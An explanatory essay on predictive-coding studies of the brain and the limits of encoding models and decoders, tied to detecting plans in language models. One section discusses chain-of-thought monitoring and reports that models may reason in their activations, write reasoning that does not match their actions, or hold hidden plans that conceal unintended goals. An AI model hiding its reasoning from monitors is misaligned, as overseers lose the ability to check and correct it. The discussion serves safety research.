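# Decoding predicted words from the brain, and what it teaches about detecting plans in language models

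## What it means to say that a brain or a model represents a coming word

People who follow a story can often tell what the next word will be. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) had fifty people guess each successive word of a podcast transcript. The average guess was right 28% of the time, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. Neuroscientists would like to know whether something similar happens when people merely listen, without being told to guess, so that the brain already holds the word, or something about it, before the speaker says it. Predictive coding, an influential theory of perception, implies that the brain does this, because in this theory the brain continually predicts its input and corrects itself against what arrives.

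To test whether a brain represents a coming word, researchers record brain activity during speech and look for a statistical relation between each word and the activity just before it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, supply the numerical descriptions of words used in these tests. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and researchers also ask whether its internal activity already represents words it will write later.

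In both fields, researchers use "represents" to make several claims of very different strength, and they can easily mistake evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

### Recording the brain during speech

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygenated blood flows in than they use up, which changes the magnetic signal that the scanner picks up. The method locates activity to within millimetres, but its timing is poor. According to the review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the signal typically peaks six to eight seconds after the neural activity that causes it. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) analysed recordings from 304 people listening to stories. The scans were 1.5 seconds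 apart and the speakers produced 2.54 words per second on average, so each scan covers nearly four words. By the time the blood signal for a given word peaks, the speaker has said another fifteen to twenty words.

Caucheteux and colleagues handled this in the standard way. They added up the numerical descriptions of all the words that fell within one scan, then had the statistical model combine these sums at six delays, spread over nine seconds, to allow for the slow rise and fall of the blood response. This method gives a usable average relation between words and signal, but it cannot recover the order of events inside a scan. An fMRI study can show that information about later words improves the fit to the signal, but it cannot show directly that the corresponding brain activity began before the word did.

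That requires a faster method. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, from outside the head, the weak magnetic fields that arise when many neurons are active together, and it tracks them millisecond by millisecond. It is poor at locating the sources of these fields, because many different arrangements of sources inside the head could produce the same field outside it. MEG also largely misses currents that point straight out towards the skull, as they do on the crowns of the brain's folds.

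Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place directly on the surface of the cortex. Because the signal does not pass through the skull, ECoG combines sub-millisecond timing with millimetre precision. Only patients who need the surgery, usually for epilepsy, can take part, and doctors choose where to place the electrodes based on medical need. Samples are therefore small. The podcast study had only nine patients, but 1,339 electrodes in total.

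### Turning words into numbers

A statistical model works with numbers, so a word such as "monkey" has to be represented as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. The individual numbers mean little, but words with related meanings have similar lists, so the embedding of "monkey" is closer to that of "ape" than to that of "tripod".

Static embeddings give a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. Two common kinds are word2vec, which is trained to predict words from their neighbours or neighbours from words, and GloVe, which also uses counts of which words occur together across a large collection of text. The usual objection to static embeddings is that they cannot distinguish a word's senses. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of "shot", which can be taken with a camera, drunk at a bar or made to win a game. Contextual embeddings deal with this by making the list depend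 on the preceding words, so "shot" gets a different list in each of these uses.

A static embedding is learned from which words occur together, so the embedding of "cookies" already holds some information about the words likely to appear near it. A contextual embedding holds information about the preceding words by design. If an embedding of the next word matches brain activity, the match may therefore come from information the embedding shares with words the listener has already heard, rather than from prediction.

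Contextual embeddings come from inside a language model, such as GPT-2, an older OpenAI model used in much of the brain research. GPT-2 first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a static embedding for each. These lists of numbers then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token from that token's current list and those of the tokens before it, using a mechanism called attention. The version that Caucheteux and colleagues used has 12 layers, each producing 768 numbers per token, and can take in about a thousand preceding tokens. The numbers at any layer are the model's activations, and they can serve as contextual embeddings.

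After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure doesn't require the model to decide on any token beyond the next one, but the model could still do so, since its activations may hold information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

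Newer systems keep this outline but may change the stack of layers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends activity through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model performs more processing steps between one token and the next than it has layers.

### Encoding models and decoders

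An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from word embeddings. The researcher takes the embeddings *X* of the words in part of a story, and the activity *Y* at one electrode or one small patch of brain in the scanner, and finds the weights *W* that bring *WX* as close to *Y* as possible. Because each embedding has hundreds of numbers, the regression can fit noise, so most studies use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The researcher then tests the model on held-out data, a part of the story not used for fitting. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on that data, corr(*WX*, *Y*).

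Brain scores are low by the standards of most sciences. The highest that Caucheteux and colleagues obtained with GPT-2 was 0.23. Much of the shortfall comes from noise in the recordings. To estimate a rough ceiling for any model, they predicted each person's activity from the average activity of other people who had heard the same story. The score of 0.23 was 60% of that ceiling, so a small score can reflect a real and fairly strong relation. But because the scores are small, a modest statistical dependence between neighbouring words may be enough to produce one of the size researchers report.

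A decoder does the reverse, predicting the word or some property of it from activity. When the activity comes from an artificial neural network, researchers call the decoder a probe. Fitting an encoding model separately at each site maps where the embeddings predict activity. A decoder usually combines activity from many sites and moments, so it can pick up information that is too weak to detect at any single one.

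That strength also makes decoders hard to interpret. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* points out that a decoder can use any activity that correlates with a feature of the stimulus, even if the activity does not explicitly encode that feature. If "entice" tends to precede the names of animals, a decoder may learn to output "animal" from activity that concerns only "entice". Encoding models can have the same problem, because the embedding of the animal's name will correlate with the embedding of "entice". Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurately predicting brain activity from a language model is evidence that the two share some information, but does not establish that they compute in the same way.

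A decoder's failure is also ambiguous, because a linear decoder that performs at chance may have missed information that is obscured by noise or encoded in a more complicated form.

### Four claims about one sentence

In the podcast, a man who had no luck photographing some animals set up his camera and "threw down some cookies to try to entice the monkeys". Given the words before it, GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, and people guessed it most often too. Suppose a researcher has recorded a listener's brain activity in the half-second before "monkeys" begins.

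The weakest claim is that this activity carries information from which the next word could be guessed. The listener has just heard "cookies" and "entice", and the activity presumably still bears traces of both. Anyone who knows English can guess an animal from those words, and a regression fitted to thousands of words can pick up the same association. Pre-onset encoding, meaning a brain score above chance for activity recorded before the word begins, would support the claim, as would a decoder that beats chance on the same activity. But a sheet of paper with the sentence printed as far as "the" would also meet this standard, because it carries the information even though it predicts nothing.

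Pre-activation is the stronger claim that the listener's brain has already activated features of "monkeys", perhaps its meaning or its first sounds, before any of the word arrives. To support this claim, the activity before the word should resemble the activity that "monkeys" evokes when people hear it, and the words already spoken should not account for the resemblance. Sentences with unexpected words help test this. If the speaker had said "children" instead, the activity beforehand should still have resembled the activity for "monkeys". Even this result is not decisive on its own, because the earlier words "cookies" and "entice" are associated with monkeys whatever the speaker says next. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) concludes that pre-onset encoding during natural listening does not reflect pre-activation. That conclusion is compatible with the weaker claim that activity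 before a word contains information about it.

Another claim is that the system represents words further ahead. When the listener hears "cookies", "monkeys" is still six words away, or about two seconds at the pace of the podcast. To support the claim, a researcher would have to show that activity at "cookies" is related to "monkeys" even after controlling for "cookies" and the five words in between. The story is also titled "Monkey in the Middle", so a listener who has monkeys in mind at that moment may be remembering them rather than looking ahead. The system could represent a later word without pre-activating the next one. The word after "cookies" is "to", and a listener could well expect an animal somewhere in the sentence without expecting "to".

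The last claim is that the system uses its representation of a later word to choose what comes next. This is hard to test in a listener, because the speaker chooses the words, but it can be tested in a language model that writes the sentence itself. Here the claim would mean that something in the model's activations at "cookies" represents "monkeys" and causes the model to write "to try to entice the" and then "monkeys". Such a state is a plan, which means that it represents a later output, and that this output and the steps towards it causally depend on it. Even a strong correlation can't establish this dependence, so researchers have to intervene. For example, they can suppress the state at "cookies" and check whether the model then writes a different sentence that doesn't mention monkeys.

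Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn this into an explicit two-part definition. First, some component of the model's activity at an earlier position in the text must point to a future token. Second, suppressing that component must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the future one, and remove the future token from the output. The middle of these three effects separates planning from what they call improvisation. Their example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model might settle on "rabbit" before it starts the second line and choose words that lead there, or it might write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. The couplet could be the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

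Some of the four claims are more uncertain for brains than for models. A language model of this kind computes a probability for every possible next token, so by its last layer it must carry information about the next token, and few would dispute that it represents that token in some sense. The open questions are whether it also represents later tokens and whether it acts on them. For a listener's brain, even pre-activation is in doubt. Researchers also have much better access to a model, because they can read every activation exactly and without delay, and they can change any of them and run the same text again.

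### Why the question matters for language models

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this practice but warns that it misses some cases and may not last. Monitoring is difficult partly because a model need not write down what it computes. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) illustrates this with the problem of how long John will take to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day. One model prints 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60 before giving its answer. Another prints only the answer, 60, so whatever it computed to get there took place in its activations. Written reasoning can also fail to match the answer or action that follows, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026)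 collects examples of this from leading systems.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. A plan could then exist in a model's activations and leave no trace in its reasoning text. Nainani and colleagues give this as one reason to study planning, since hidden plans might let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. Rhymes are a convenient place to start because researchers know in advance roughly which later words to look for.

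## Measuring word information in brain activity before the word is heard

Much of the dispute about pre-activation concerns one experiment, the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues. Other researchers have since repeated its method on new recordings. *Language Models*, a 2026 commentary in the journal eLife, summarises the reasoning behind it: if brain activity carries information about a word before the listener hears it, that is strong and direct evidence that the brain is predicting.

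### The listeners and the guessing test

Ten epilepsy patients listened to the whole podcast while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers excluded one patient whose recordings contained too much epileptic activity, which left nine. Of the 1,339 electrodes, 1,106 were on the left side of the brain, so the main analyses use that side. Nobody asked the patients to guess words or told them that the study was about prediction. Afterwards, the patients answered a questionnaire to check that they had understood the story.

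The podcast lasts 30 minutes and contains 5,113 words, or about 2.8 per second. To measure how predictable the words were, Goldstein and colleagues recruited 300 other people online and gave each group of fifty a different sixth of the transcript. Participants saw up to ten preceding words, typed a guess, saw the correct word and moved on to the next. Those with a later part of the story first listened to everything before it. The average success rate was 28%, but for about 600 of the words, more than 70% of participants guessed correctly. These words occurred not only at the ends of sentences, and they included nouns and verbs as well as words like "the" and "of".

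The researchers then ran GPT-2 on the same transcript. The share of people who guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability that GPT-2 gave it. The correlation was 0.46 when GPT-2 had only the two preceding words as context, and it levelled off at about a hundred words of context. For 49.1% of words, the most common human guess was also GPT-2's top prediction. GPT-2 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for what people expect when asked to guess, though not necessarily for what they expect when just listening.

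### Fitting a regression at every lag

Each electrode records a rapidly changing voltage. Goldstein and colleagues measured the strength of its fluctuations between 70 and 200 cycles per second, because this tracks how much the nearby neurons are firing. Software marked when each word in the audio begins, and a listener corrected the timings by hand. All later measurements are timed from the start of the word, so a lag of −500 ms means half a second before the word begins.

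At one electrode and one lag, the procedure works as follows. For every word in the podcast, the researchers average the activity over a 200 ms window around that lag, which gives one number per word. They then fit a regression that predicts these numbers from the words' GloVe embeddings, each of which has 50 numbers. They fit it on 90% of the words, predict the activity for the other 10%, and repeat this ten times so that every word is held out once. The brain score at lag *τ*, calculated across all words, is then:

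*r*(*τ*) = corr(*w*(*τ*) · *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ(*τ*))

Here *x*ₜ is the embedding of word *t*, *y*ₜ(*τ*) is the average activity around lag *τ* from that word's onset, and *w*(*τ*) is a set of 50 weights. The researchers repeat the procedure at 161 lags, from two seconds before onset to two seconds after, in steps of 25 ms. They fit new weights for each lag and electrode, so the relation between words and activity can differ before and after onset. They chose the held-out words at random, so most of these had close neighbours among the words used for fitting.

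The window and the filters blur the timing slightly. A 200 ms window centred on −100 ms ends at word onset, so Goldstein and colleagues treat lags of −100 ms and earlier as containing only activity from before the word. But they also report that their filtering can mix in activity from up to 93 ms later, so a lag has to be about −193 ms or earlier to be completely free of activity from after onset. This blur is too small to explain an effect several hundred milliseconds before the word, but it makes scores in the last 200 ms before onset hard to interpret.

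To choose electrodes, the researchers scrambled each electrode's signal, keeping its general rhythm but breaking its relation to the words. They reran the analysis on 5,000 scrambled versions and kept the electrodes whose real peak score was higher than scrambling could plausibly produce. This selected 160 electrodes on the left side, in early auditory areas, motor cortex and language areas. The test protects against chance correlations, but it can't separate prediction from lingering responses to earlier words, because scrambling destroys both.

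### How early the signal appears

The brain score with GloVe embeddings, averaged over the 160 electrodes, was already above chance about 800 ms before word onset and peaked 150 to 200 ms after it. Word2vec embeddings gave similar results. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings so that each occurrence of a word got an unrelated embedding, the score stayed near zero at all lags.

With contextual embeddings from GPT-2, the score was above chance as early as four seconds before the word. These embeddings also predicted activity at more electrodes, 208 on the left side, including 71 where GloVe embeddings had not. The early score does not show that the brain predicts words four seconds ahead.

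The reason is that Goldstein and colleagues took each word's contextual embedding from GPT-2's activations at the preceding token, because GPT-2 computes its prediction of the word from those activations. They used the last of 48 layers in a large version of the model. The "embedding of *monkeys*" is thus GPT-2's state after processing "to try to entice the". It contains only what can be inferred about monkeys from the earlier text, along with a good deal of information about that text itself. Four seconds before "monkeys", the speaker was about eleven words back, around "tripod". That word was also in GPT-2's input, so GPT-2's state could correlate with the brain's response to "tripod" even if the listener predicted nothing.

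Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, say the timing of such results is difficult to interpret for this reason. They used only GloVe when comparing predictable with unpredictable words.

Goldstein and colleagues recognised that a contextual embedding mixes a summary of the past with a prediction, and they tried to find out which mattered. They joined the GloVe embeddings of the ten preceding words to that of the current word and compressed the result to 50 numbers. Before word onset, this combined embedding scored higher than the current word's GloVe embedding alone, so adding words the listener had already heard improved the score. GPT-2's contextual embeddings scored higher still. This further advantage could come either from GPT-2's predictions or from its summarising the past more efficiently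 than a compressed list of ten words. Goldstein and colleagues interpret it as better compression of context.

They also averaged GPT-2's embeddings over all occurrences of each word, which lowered the score to GloVe's level. Swapping embeddings between occurrences of the same word also lowered it substantially. The context of each occurrence clearly matters, but both manipulations remove the summary of the past and the prediction together.

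Later papers often give a different figure. Schönmann and colleagues and *Reassessing prediction in the brain* both summarise the podcast result as encoding up to two seconds before word onset, which matches neither the 800 ms for GloVe nor the four seconds for GPT-2. The standard analysis goes back only two seconds, so the figure probably means that the score was still above chance at the earliest lag tested. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* also analysed the same recordings, using activations at the word itself from a middle layer of a smaller GPT-2, and found positive scores up to one second before word onset. These onset times are hard to interpret without knowing which embedding was used and how far back the analysis went.

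### Decoding the word from many electrodes

Goldstein and colleagues also ran the analysis in the other direction, training a neural network to take 625 ms of activity from more than a hundred electrodes and output a word embedding. They compared this output with the embeddings of all the words in the podcast to find the closest match. To have enough examples of each word, they included only words that occurred at least five times, which make up 69% of the transcript.

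The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the decoder performs. For a given word, it is the probability that the decoder scores that word higher at a moment when it occurred than at a moment when some other word did. Guessing gives 0.5. The decoder reached an average AUC of 0.74 with GPT-2 embeddings and 0.68 with GloVe embeddings.

These two figures come from a window centred 150 ms after word onset, which runs from about 160 ms before the word to 460 ms after it. Most of the activity was therefore recorded while the listener was already hearing the word, so the figures are not evidence about prediction. The evidence about upcoming words comes from earlier windows. The GPT-2 decoder was already better than chance in windows centred about one second before onset, which end roughly 700 ms before the word begins. Performance fell to chance more than two seconds from onset.

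Schönmann and colleagues warn that the decoder's information could still come from the brain's response to earlier words. They also warn that a nonlinear decoder, such as this neural network, may make the problem worse by picking up subtler relations than a linear model could.

### Controls for the words already heard

Schönmann and colleagues describe how a regression can score above chance before word onset even if the brain predicts nothing. Suppose the embedding of the preceding word predicts the activity that word evokes, so that *y*ₜ₋₁ ≈ *Wx*ₜ₋₁. Suppose also that neighbouring embeddings are related closely enough to estimate the earlier one roughly from the later one, so that *x*ₜ₋₁ ≈ *Ax*ₜ. Then *WAx*ₜ roughly estimates the activity before word *t*, and a regression can find the combined weights *WA* directly. For example, anyone told that the current word is "Holmes" can guess that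 the listener has just heard "Sherlock", and so can guess something about the listener's brain activity a moment ago.

Goldstein and colleagues were aware of this problem and ran several controls for it.

**Arbitrary embeddings.** GloVe embeddings are an obvious source of the relation *A*, so the researchers replaced them with random ones, giving each distinct word its own fixed list of 50 random numbers. The random list for "monkeys" is no closer to the list for "ape" than to the one for "tripod". The score before onset was lower than with GloVe but still above chance, so the effect does not depend entirely on relations built into GloVe. However, a random list still identifies its word, and if the same pair of words occurs several times in the podcast, the regression can learn the link between them from the podcast.

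The researchers therefore removed pairs of neighbouring words that occurred more than once and reran the analysis with arbitrary embeddings, so that no pair among the held-out words had also appeared among the words used for fitting. The score stayed above chance. But a word can follow similar words without following the same one twice. If "monkeys" comes once after "the", once after "these" and once after "some", no pair repeats, yet each time the listener has just heard a short, common word that probably evokes much the same response. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* acknowledges that relations between words further apart also remain.

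**Adding the current word to the previous one.** Another control compared two models that predicted brain activity. One used only the arbitrary embedding of the previous word, and the other also used the embedding of the current word. The second model did significantly better before the current word's onset. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the activity contained information about the current word beyond what the previous word supplies. It may, but the current word also carries information about words further back. In "entice the monkeys", the previous word, "the", gives almost no clue that the listener heard "entice" just before it, while "monkeys" gives a better one. Adding "monkeys" could therefore improve the prediction of activity left over from "entice", and the control cannot detect this.

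**Projecting out the previous word.** The researchers also removed from each GloVe embedding the part that points in the same direction as the previous word's embedding:

*x*′ₜ = *x*ₜ − [(*x*ₜ · *x*ₜ₋₁) / (*x*ₜ₋₁ · *x*ₜ₋₁)] *x*ₜ₋₁

The score before onset remained significant. However, this operation removes only direct similarity between the two words' embeddings, and one word can predict another without being similar to it. "He" makes "goes" more likely than "go", whether or not the embeddings of "he" and "goes" are similar. Schönmann and colleagues used a more general method, residualisation, which removes everything in a word's embedding that a linear regression can predict from the previous word's embedding.

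*Reassessing prediction in the brain* applied stricter controls to the same podcast recordings. It removed the influence of the eight preceding words, about two seconds of speech, and separated the fitting and testing data in time instead of mixing them at random. The score before onset hardly changed. Removing repeated pairs as well lowered it only slightly. So pre-onset encoding is not an artefact of the original analysis, and correlations between neighbouring embeddings do not seem to account for it. However, this is weaker evidence for prediction because Schönmann and colleagues found that recorded speech, which cannot predict anything, also passes the tests based on removing repeated pairs and the previous word.

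Goldstein and colleagues also gave each word the GloVe embedding of a different word and kept the assignment fixed, so that "David" might always have the embedding of "court". The score dropped. They took this to mean that brain activity reflects the relations between words that GloVe captures. This is plausible, but the same relations would also let a regression work backwards from a word to its neighbours.

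### The wrong-guess test

The remaining control is the most persuasive, because it uses words that GPT-2 predicted but the speaker didn't say. Early in the podcast, the speaker says "Our story begins deep in the rainforests of Indonesia". After "deep in the", GPT-2's top prediction is "ocean". If a listener makes the same prediction, the brain activity just before "rainforests" should be related to "ocean". Once the listener has heard the word, the activity should be related to "rainforests" instead.

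Goldstein and colleagues counted a word as correctly predicted if it was among GPT-2's five most probable next words. That gave 2,886 correctly predicted words and 1,762 incorrectly predicted ones. They fitted encoding models to the GloVe embeddings of the correctly predicted words, of GPT-2's wrong guesses, and of the unexpected words the speaker said instead.

Before word onset, the brain score was high for GPT-2's guesses, whether right or wrong. After onset, the activity followed the word the speaker had actually said. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the online participants' guesses, and when they counted only GPT-2's most probable word as correct. They wrote that the analysis "unequivocally disentangles" prediction before a word from comprehension after it.

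This looked like the strongest evidence for three reasons. A relation between "rainforests" and the words before it cannot explain why the activity is related to "ocean". Activity leaking backwards through the filters cannot explain it either, because the listener never heard "ocean" at that point and any leak would favour "rainforests". A brain that predicts words should also produce exactly this result, including activity related to words it wrongly predicted.

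The researchers also found that, before word onset, the overall level of activity was higher when GPT-2 was more confident about the next word. They measured confidence with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*), which is summed over all possible next words and is low when a few of them have most of the probability. About 400 ms after onset, activity was instead higher for words with high surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability GPT-2 had given the word. This response to surprising words shows that context affects how the brain processes a word. But because it comes after the word's onset, it could reflect the extra difficulty of fitting an unexpected word into the sentence, and some researchers interpret it that way.

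### Whether the preceding words could explain the wrong guesses

GPT-2 computes the guess "ocean" from words the listener has just heard, which suggests an objection to the wrong-guess test. The objection is an inference from how the test works, and neither Goldstein and colleagues nor Schönmann and colleagues tested it directly.

A listener's brain could keep fading traces of recent words without ever predicting the next one. Just before "rainforests", its activity would still carry a trace of "deep". GPT-2's guess, "ocean", often occurs with "deep" in text, so the two words' GloVe embeddings are probably related. Across thousands of words, a regression from GPT-2's guesses to this listener's brain activity could therefore score above chance simply because the guesses are related to the words the listener just heard.

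The guesses should even do better than the words the speaker said. GPT-2 chooses the word that best fits the preceding text, and an unexpected word fits it less well, so the guess will usually carry more information about what came before. A listener who remembered the earlier words but predicted nothing could therefore show the same pattern that Goldstein and colleagues found, in which the guesses did better before onset. After onset, the spoken word would do better because the listener is hearing it.

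The problem extends beyond GloVe and the "ocean" example. GPT-2's top guess *g* is a function of the preceding words *c*, *g* = *f*(*c*), so identical contexts always give the same guess. Any relation between brain activity and the guess is therefore also a relation between brain activity and the context. Confidence has the same limitation, since GPT-2 computes it from the same words. Using human guesses does not solve the problem, because online participants made them from the same transcript, and nobody knows what the nine patients themselves expected at each word.

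The listeners may still have been predicting, and if they were, the wrong-guess result would be expected. But the same result might appear without prediction, and the test does not estimate how high the score would be from memory alone. Goldstein and colleagues describe their controls for the previous word in analyses of the words the speaker said, not of GPT-2's wrong guesses.

One could get such an estimate by using the same wrong guesses to predict the sound of the podcast just before each word. If they predicted the sound about as well as they predict brain activity, the wrong-guess result would be much weaker evidence of prediction. Schönmann and colleagues did a similar analysis and found that predictable words have an advantage over unpredictable ones in recorded speech too, but they compared words that speakers had actually said, not wrong guesses. They suggest that a brain score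 might indicate prediction if it is clearly higher than the stimulus alone can produce. The same standard would make sense for wrong guesses.

Even a score above that baseline would not establish pre-activation. The procedure fits new weights at every lag, so a high score for "ocean" before onset means only that some set of weights connects the guesses to the activity. A listener who had pre-activated "ocean" should also show part of the activity that hearing "ocean" normally evokes, but the wrong-guess test does not compare the activity before onset with the activity evoked by hearing the word.

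## Measuring how many words ahead the cortex appears to look

The podcast study tested whether brain activity carries information about the next word. Caucheteux and colleagues asked how many words ahead this information extends, and whether that distance varies across the cortex. Some versions of predictive coding theory imply that it does, with lower regions predicting the immediate future and higher regions predicting meaning over longer periods. Earlier brain studies had mostly used surprisal, which reduces a prediction to one number about the next word. A correlation with surprisal suggests that expectations matter, but it doesn't show what the listener expected or how far ahead.

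### Adding future words to an encoding model

The recordings come from Narratives, a public collection of fMRI data from 345 people who listened to 27 English stories lasting 7 to 56 minutes. After excluding noisy recordings, the researchers kept data from 304 people, who each heard 26 minutes of stories on average. They took word embeddings from the eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers, because earlier work had found that this layer fits brain activity best.

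For each small patch of cortex, they compared two encoding models. One predicts the fMRI signal from GPT-2's activations at the current word, *X*. The other also receives a forecast window, *X̃*(*d*), which consists of GPT-2's activations at seven consecutive words, the last of them *d* words after the current one. The forecast score is the difference between the two brain scores:

*F*(*d*) = *R*(*X* ⊕ *X̃*(*d*)) − *R*(*X*)

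*R* is the brain score, and ⊕ joins the two lists of numbers. A positive score means the words in the window help predict the signal.

At *d* = 8, the window contains words 2 to 8 after the current word. If the current word is "cookies" in "some cookies to try to entice the monkeys", the window skips "to" and contains "try to entice the monkeys" and the next two words. At the average pace of 2.54 words per second, the eighth word comes 3.15 seconds after the current one, or about two scans later. The researchers moved the window from *d* = −10, where it contains only words from the past, to *d* = 30. (The formula printed in the paper starts the window one word earlier, which would make it eight words long, but the description and the worked examples all have seven.)

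Seven words with 768 numbers each make 5,376 numbers, which is too many for a regression on half an hour of scans. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations that keep most of the variation. They reduced *X* to 20 numbers and the window to another 20, so the second model always has twice as many predictors as the first. Without this compression, both the brain scores and the gain from future words were slightly larger.

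If future words were irrelevant, the forecast score would be the same at every distance. Caucheteux and colleagues reasoned that a peak beyond the next word would show how far ahead GPT-2 would have to predict to resemble the brain most closely.

### What the peak at eight words means

The average forecast score was highest at *d* = 8, where the window raised the brain score by 23%, with a spread of 9 percentage points across people. The gain was largest in areas that usually respond to language.

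The researchers ran several checks, described most fully in an earlier preprint, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms*. When they filled the window with words picked at random from all the stories, the brain score did not improve, so adding predictors is not enough by itself to raise the score. Seven other language models gave a similar gain, which also peaked at around eight words. These checks make a statistical accident unlikely. But the random words are unrelated to the passage the listener is hearing, so that check can't show whether the real windows help because they carry information about the coming words or about the passage in general.

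The number eight may partly reflect the width of the window. A seven-word window contains only future words from *d* = 7 onward, so *d* = 8 is the second such position. At smaller distances, part of the window repeats the current word and earlier ones, which *X* already describes. Suppose that each of the next several words helps a little and that nearer words help more. The score would then rise until the window had left the current word behind and fall soon afterwards. It would peak near 7 or 8 even if nothing in the brain were specially tuned to that distance.

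The preprint partly answers this concern with a growing window, which contains every word from the next one up to the *d*th. The best length was 7.9 words on average, which agrees with the main result. But if the analysis compresses every window to 20 numbers, adding distant words leaves less room for near ones, so the best length also depends on that trade-off. Researchers could test this directly by using fixed windows of, say, three and twelve words and checking whether the peak moves. For now, the result supports the claim that information about the next several words improves the fit, but not that the brain looks eight words ahead.

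### How a slow blood response could produce the gain

The words in the window come after the current word, but the listener may already have heard them by the time of the scan that the model is predicting, because the regression combines word embeddings at several delays. For a word spoken six seconds before a scan, the forecast window at *d* = 8 contains words spoken between about 5.2 and 2.9 seconds before that scan. The listener has heard all of them, and the blood signal has probably begun to respond to them. The window could therefore improve the fit because the brain responded to those words after hearing them.

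The simpler model includes these words too, since each of them is the "current word" at a shorter delay. But its description of them is compressed, summed over the four or so words in each scan. The window gives the regression a second description of the same words, with slightly different timing. If the first description is incomplete, the second can improve the score even if the listener predicts nothing.

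Caucheteux and colleagues mention the low temporal resolution of fMRI only as an obstacle to studying predictions about units smaller than a word. A peer reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* thinks this low resolution probably explains the whole gain from future words, because that study did not find the gain in MEG or ECoG recordings.

### What GPT-2's own continuations add

Another problem is that the embeddings in the window are contextual, so they carry information about the future but also describe the current word and the earlier part of the story a second time. The window could therefore raise the brain score by restoring details of the past that the 20 numbers for *X* left out.

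The researchers recognised this, and in the preprint they ask how much of the gain comes from "a different way to represent past words". To find out, they gave GPT-2 the story up to the current word and had it write a continuation. They then built forecast windows from GPT-2's activations for the words it had written, instead of those for the real future words, and recomputed the forecast scores. They did this both with GPT-2 always choosing the most probable word and with random sampling.

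The invented continuations also raised the brain score, though less than the real words did. GPT-2 computes each continuation from the preceding words (and, in the second version, random draws), so the continuation contains no information about what the speaker says next beyond what those words supply. Some gain is therefore possible without using the real upcoming words. It might arise because listeners make predictions similar to GPT-2's, or equally because the continuation restates the preceding words in a useful form, for example by making the topic of the passage more explicit. The wrong-guess test in the podcast study has the same ambiguity.

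The preprint attributes the advantage of the real words to GPT-2's imperfect predictions. If listeners predict the story better than GPT-2 does, the real words will match their predictions more closely. That is possible, but it would require a lot of foresight from listeners. Participants in the podcast study were usually wrong even when guessing just the next word, and GPT-2's probabilities closely tracked their guesses. Listeners might still foresee the general meaning of the next few seconds without foreseeing the words, as Caucheteux and colleagues suggest. However, the blood response offers a simpler explanation, which is that listeners went on to hear the real words and never heard GPT-2's.

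A window of static embeddings would help to separate these possibilities, because a later word's static embedding is not computed from the current passage. It would not separate them fully, because neighbouring words are statistically related and the blood response would still be slow.

### A difference of one-third of a second

The claim that some regions look further ahead rests on the forecast distance, *d*\*, the distance at which the forecast score is highest. Caucheteux and colleagues calculated it for each person and each patch of cortex, averaged the results, and found longer distances in prefrontal areas than in temporal areas. In their main numerical example, the distance was 0.9 words longer, with a margin of 0.2, in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area low in the frontal lobe, than in the anterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove towards the front of the temporal lobe.

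At 2.54 words per second, 0.9 words is about 0.35 seconds, less than a quarter of the 1.5 seconds between scans. Averaging over 304 people can still reveal a shift shorter than the time between scans, because words fall at different points within scans. The difference was also statistically reliable. But the difference is in which window gives the best fit, and things other than prediction could produce a shift that small.

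One of them is noise, which can put the highest point of a forecast-score curve almost anywhere in the tested range of −10 to 30. Random peaks in that range average about 10, so noise tends to pull an average distance of 8 upwards. GPT-2's brain scores were highest in auditory and temporal areas, so the frontal curves were probably noisier, and this alone could make frontal regions appear to forecast slightly further.

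Because the peak of a flat curve is misleading, the researchers excluded patches where the score at eight words was not reliably different from the score at zero. But they applied this test across the whole group, so many individual curves in the remaining patches could still have been nearly flat. Repeating the analysis with a range of −20 to 20 would show how much this matters, because random peaks would then average zero and noise would pull the distances down instead.

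Regions may also differ in when their signals rise and fall. *Beyond the canonical HRF* measured fMRI responses to changes in visual contrast while people watched short films, and found systematic differences in peak timing between brain networks. The differences can be much larger during stories. *Information flow across the cortical timescale hierarchy during narrative construction* (Chang, Nastase and Hasson, 2022) compared the timing of signals across six networks and eight stories. One language network lagged 1.5 seconds behind the auditory areas, and part of the default mode network, a set of regions that includes the medial prefrontal cortex, lagged six seconds behind that language network.

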